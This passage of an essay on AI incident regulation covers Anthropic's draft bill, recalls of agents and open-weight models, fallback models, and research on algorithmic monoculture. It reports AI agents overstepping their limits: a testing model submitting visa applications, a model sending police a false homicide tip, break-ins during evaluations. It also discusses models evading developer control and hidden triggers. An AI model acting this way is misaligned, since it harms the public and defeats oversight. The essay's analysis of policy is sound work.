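The United States has no comparable law. When the government wanted to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used export controls, which Congress had not designed for that purpose. Other existing laws mostly apply after harm has occurred. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, argues that companies are liable under consumer protection law for what their autonomous agents do, though criminal hacking laws may not reach as far. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it doesn't establish who has the authority to stop a faulty model immediately.

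In October the White House tried to fill part of the gap. Anthropic had reported to the State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a homicide. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, announced that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. Its leaders called this process "not optional" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

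*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But the statement named no penalty for a company that does not respond, as Curi and colleagues point out. It also demanded reports and remedies without claiming a power to take a model out of service.

### The court test in Anthropic's draft bill

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would create such a power but set a high threshold for using it. Politico published the text on 16 October. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from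 a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order and make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how much a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. These details come from *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), which is strongly critical of the draft.

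Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft requires the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. The threshold partly addresses this objection, because the court must find a risk of catastrophe before it weighs the harm of blocking. Even so, a judge who only has to list the harms of blocking a model may well lean towards leaving it in use.

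The draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim reports that state legislatures and courts would lose the power to suspend a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, and Calvin concluded that a court order against a model would probably be harder to get than it is now. Anthropic later told lawmakers that it would rewrite the draft's wording on state law, which it called "not precise enough".

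There is a reasonable case for involving a judge. Under a law like the draft, officials would presumably have had to show a court their evidence against Fable 5 in June, even if privately. Hashim traces the draft to Anthropic's experience of being targeted by a "capricious" executive branch.

The word "imminent" is the main difficulty for shared faults. ASN could not have shown in October 2016 that a steam generator was about to break, and it ordered checks partly to find out whether one might. As reported, the draft contains no similar power to take a model out of service for inspection. Its damage threshold would also exclude some very widespread faults. If a defect let thieves take $900 from each of a million users, the $900 million loss would fall below the threshold, and the court could not block the model.

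The draft relies on independent evaluators to find problems early. They would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, provides for standards and licensing, but Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better on company security and on models that escape containment.

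### The call to recall internet-connected agents

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wanted the government to go much further. On 26 September, in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), he complained that it had ordered neither an investigation nor a product recall. Two weeks later, after news of Anthropic's incidents, he called for a temporary recall of all such agents in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026). He compared them to a car with defective brakes and dismissed the White House's reporting rule as "anemic".

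Marcus also quoted an interview with David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI. Robinson said that losing control of AI could do far more harm than a meltdown at one nuclear power station, and that the AI industry's internal controls were "nowhere near" what people expect of a nuclear plant.

Commenters on the post supported holding the companies accountable, though one objected to the claim that "the AI can't be trusted" and blamed the people using it. The administration did not order a recall. In late November, Marcus was still warning in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026) that nobody could control these agents and no independent panel reviewed models before release the way the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs.

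A car recall isn't a close match for what Marcus proposes. In a typical recall, the manufacturer writes to owners and repairs the fault for free, and most people keep driving until their appointment. Marcus wants agents off the market until companies have fixed them, which is closer to grounding an aircraft type. He doesn't say what test would show that the agents were fixed.

A market recall would also not have covered some of the incidents that prompted the call for one. The visa applications came from a testing model, and the break-ins that Anthropic found in July happened during its own evaluations. Developers could keep running such tests even after every customer had lost access. A rule about what models may reach during testing would address those cases more directly, without affecting customers.

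Marcus is right that a duty to report doesn't stop anything. The call to remove agents' internet access is also fairly narrow, since the rest of the model would stay in service. Regulators could apply that restriction first to agents that can send messages, spend money or change files without a person's approval. Marcus made a milder proposal in a PBS interview, *artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, where he asked for industry standards that evolve over time, as in finance, where a firm that ignores best practice is in violation. Such standards could at least define what "fixed" means before the next recall debate.

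### Reaching copies that people have downloaded

A legal order is only useful if someone can carry it out. The developer of a hosted model can switch it off on its own machines and ask cloud platforms to do the same. The Fable 5 halt showed that the developer should also build narrower switches in advance, such as for a single tool, region or group of customers, and test them on live systems.

The developer of an open-weight model has no such switch. The AI Act describes recall as getting an AI system back, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and the developer can't do any of these to a file on someone else's computer. It may also lack the legal right, because many open models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants an irrevocable right to use and copy them.

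Removing the model from download platforms stops new copies from spreading through the usual channels, and works best in the first hours. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta had given only to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but people had already shared the files through a peer-to-peer network and copies stayed available. Similarly, PyPI's quarantine of LiteLLM stopped downloads but did not remove the package from machines that already had it.

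The developer can do more through the companies that run open-weight models for others. Suppose 100,000 copies of a faulty model are in use. Hosting companies run 60,000 and replace them all. Businesses that receive a notice run another 30,000 and update two-thirds of them. The last 10,000 belong to people the developer can't contact. That leaves 20,000 faulty copies in use, a fifth of the total.

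How much those copies matter depends on whom the fault hurts. Notices and patches work well if the fault lets strangers steal the user's files, because most users will want the repair once they hear about it. They hardly work at all if the model gives dangerous help to anyone who asks in a certain way, because the people who want that help will keep the old version. A developer that can't tolerate that kind of fault has to find it before publishing the weights.

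Publishing a notice also reveals the fault to attackers. The developer of a hosted model can repair it before disclosing the fault, but users of an open-weight model have to be told before they can repair their own copies, and some will take weeks. The developer can reduce the danger by giving large hosting companies the patch in confidence a few days early, then publishing the notice and the patch together. The patch might be new weights, a filter that blocks the attack, or a changed setting in the serving software. A filter or changed setting is much quicker to install than a new model that needs testing from scratch.

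Most of this depends on arrangements made at release. Developers can ask users to sign up for safety notices and publish a checksum for every version so that users can identify which one they have. They can also use the licence to require updates. The licence for the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Such a clause gives companies a legal reason to install updates, though it won't sway criminals.

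### Reserve capacity

France's nuclear regulator, ASN, was already advising in 2013 that the electricity system should have enough margin to cope with a fault so serious that the regulator would have to stop many reactors, whatever the consequences for the power supply. Its successor, ASNR, repeated the advice in its report on 2025, with stress corrosion as the recent example. It called sufficient margins "essential" and said that energy planners must consider the future of the present reactors well in advance because new power stations take so long to build.

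A reserve sized for ordinary breakdowns is too small for a shared fault. If each of the sixteen reactors most vulnerable to stress corrosion had a 5% chance of being down on a given day, and breakdowns were independent, three or fewer would be down on 99% of days. A reserve equal to three reactors would therefore nearly always be enough. But a serious shared fault could stop all sixteen at once, and France would lose 21.4 GW, just over a third of its nuclear capacity.

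Spare capacity also affects safety decisions, because it makes it possible to act on a suspected fault before it is confirmed. If a regulator and an operator expect a halt to cause blackouts, the regulator will be more reluctant to order one and the operator will be more inclined to believe that the cracks are shallow.

A shared fault that appeared late in the reactors' lives might be too expensive to repair, so some of the lost capacity might never come back. ASNR reviews each reactor for only ten years ahead, which is too short for decisions about new power stations, so it has asked EDF to study now whether the reactors can run to 60 years and beyond. ASNR plans to identify the main obstacles by the end of 2026.

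### A fallback that does not share the fault

For an organisation that depends on one AI model, the equivalent of a reserve power station is another way to do the same work. Each alternative protects against some events but fails in others.

| Fallback | Works if | May fail if |
|---|---|---|
| An older version from the same developer | A recent update caused the fault | Both versions learned the fault from the same data, or an order covers all the developer's models |
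| Another company's hosted model | The fault or order concerns one developer | Both models have the same weakness, or everyone switches to it at once |
| A downloaded open-weight model | A hosted service disappears for any reason | The organisation lacks the machines to run it, or the copy has an unpatched fault of its own |
| People doing the work by hand | Every suitable model has the fault | Staff have left or lost practice |

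An open-weight model is hard to recall, and for the same reason it could serve as spare capacity. A government letter to the developer can't take away existing copies overnight, so a hospital could keep one on its own machines for its most urgent tasks, even if it normally uses a better hosted model.

An organisation can't test a fallback model for a fault that no one has discovered, but it can choose one that has different weights, comes from a different developer and, as far as anyone knows, wasn't trained on the outputs of the same model. It can also run its main model and the fallback on its own past tasks and count how often both get the same task wrong. This is worth doing because capable models from different companies share more errors than one might hope. Once someone publishes a way to reproduce the fault, the organisation should try it on the fallback before switching over.

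Suppose an organisation has a 10% chance each year of having to shut down its main model because of a fault. If the fallback model shares such faults half the time, the chance of losing both is 5% a year, compared with 1% if it shares them a tenth of the time.

The fallback also has to work when it is needed. Instructions written for one model may produce poor answers from another, a different answer format can break the software that reads it, and a data protection officer may not have approved the second supplier. Sending a small share of routine requests, say 5%, through the fallback at all times would reveal most of these problems while they are still easy to fix. The organisation should also rehearse a complete switch at a busy hour to check whether the fallback can carry the full load.

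Spare capacity may be the hardest part. Suppose one model handles 40% of a market's requests and two others handle 30% each, and each of the smaller two has room for a fifth more than it currently serves. If the largest model stops, the other two can take on requests equal to 12% of the market, which is less than a third of the displaced work. Most of the largest model's customers would find their fallback full, even if all of them had planned for one.

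A customer can pay a supplier to reserve capacity, but whether this is worthwhile depends on what an outage would cost. If losing the model costs a company €200,000 a day, and it expects one withdrawal as long as Fable 5's 19 days every ten years, the average loss is €380,000 a year. A fallback that costs less than this and would prevent the whole loss pays for itself. For many small businesses, a fallback would cost more than it saves, and waiting a few weeks is the sensible plan. A hospital or a power company shouldn't consider only its own lost revenue, because patients and households would bear much of the harm.

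### The case for one good design

Using many different designs would reduce shared faults, but it would also make solutions harder to share. EDF developed one ultrasonic method for stress corrosion and used it at every site, and it could apply lessons from Civaux and Penly at plants where it had not yet found a crack. With 56 unrelated reactors, EDF would have had far more to work out from scratch. AI developers have the same advantage when they repair one classifier and protect every deployment that relies on it.

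Using different model designs doesn't reduce the average number of faulty systems. Suppose each design has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault. If ten companies all use one design, there is a 10% chance that all ten systems are faulty and a 90% chance that none is. If each company uses a different design and the faults are independent, the chance that all ten are faulty falls to one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one is faulty rises to 65%. In both cases, an average of one company in ten has a faulty system.

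Variety among models also makes faults harder to find. If a tester splits 30,000 trials evenly among ten models instead of running them all on one, the chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 fault in a model that has it drops from 95% to 26%.

Whether variety helps depends on how harm adds up. For electricity, losing all the plants at once is far worse than losing each of them in turn, which favours variety. Variety also helps when one model checks another's code. But if a company gives ten different models access to the same secret files, variety makes theft more likely, because a thief needs only one of the models to be vulnerable.

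### When a better shared algorithm gives worse results

Variety can also help when there is no sudden fault. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms can both end up worse off by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each had before.

In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms can't see each candidate's true value, so each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that both firms can buy. The algorithm makes fewer errors, but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

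A small invented example shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A human evaluator ranks them correctly 80% of the time and in reverse order 20% of the time, independently of the other firm's evaluator. The algorithm ranks them correctly 88% of the time and in reverse order 12% of the time. The table gives the average value of one firm's hire.

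| This firm's choice | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own evaluator | 5.48 | 5.21 |
| Algorithm | 6.01 | 5.40 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 5.40 each. They would have got 5.48 each if both had kept their own evaluators. The difference comes from common-mode failure. The shared algorithm reverses the order 12% of the time, and both firms then pass over the best candidate. Two independent evaluators both reverse the order only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and otherwise one of the firms hires the best candidate.

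Kleinberg and Raghavan proved their theorem for a broad class of ranking errors under two conditions. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each list's first candidate is still better on average than its second. The other is that the firm hiring second does better if the firm hiring first uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces the paradox.

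The effect is often small. In one of the paper's examples, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4%. The effect can also disappear, because one standard model of ranking errors violates the first condition, and under that model the firms should use the most accurate ranking available. In the invented example, the shared algorithm becomes the better choice if the second candidate is worth 6 instead of 2, since the two firms then get 7.40 each with it and 6.84 without. An algorithm much more accurate than people is also better, even when everyone shares it.

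### A defence of monoculture

Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden have since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that critics have overstated the case against shared algorithms. They start with the worry, which also concerned Bommasani and colleagues, that a person rejected by one algorithm will be shut out everywhere. They reply that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. With three candidates and two jobs, one person is left without work whether or not the firms share a ranking. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being that person either way.

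They also consider whether a shared algorithm would make people's own efforts count for less, or encourage them to game it, and find that these effects can go either way. They give more weight to the arguments about information. Several independent algorithms combine more information than any one of them has, and are more likely to lead to an overlooked option being tried. In their simulations, firms with separate algorithms usually hired better people than firms that shared one of similar quality.

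But a shared algorithm can combine the separate ones. When Hedden and Raghavan averaged all the firms' estimates into one ranking that every firm used, it produced the best hires of all, slightly better than those from the separate algorithms. They admit that this may be impractical, because someone would still have to pay to build each algorithm.

Hedden and Raghavan's defence is convincing for hiring but applies poorly to many other uses of AI, because it relies on a fixed number of places, so that one applicant's loss is another's gain. If every hospital uses the same model and it misses a certain tumour, no other patient benefits, and a second opinion from another hospital doesn't help. Hedden and Raghavan say that medicine and criminal justice have a different structure and leave them to future work.

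They also don't assess the kind of event that hit EDF, in which a hidden fault suddenly makes many systems unsafe. They warn against relying on the usual quick analogy with crops, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest. That warning is fair, but the stress corrosion outages and the LiteLLM compromise are actual cases of a hidden shared fault, and an average over normal years doesn't capture them.

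Combining several models also helps against faults of this kind, provided the models differ. If three models vote and one has a hidden trigger, the other two can outvote it. But the software that counts the votes then becomes a shared component, as does the software that connects a company to its main and fallback models. In March 2026, a company that reached both models through a compromised version of LiteLLM could have lost the access keys to both on the same day.
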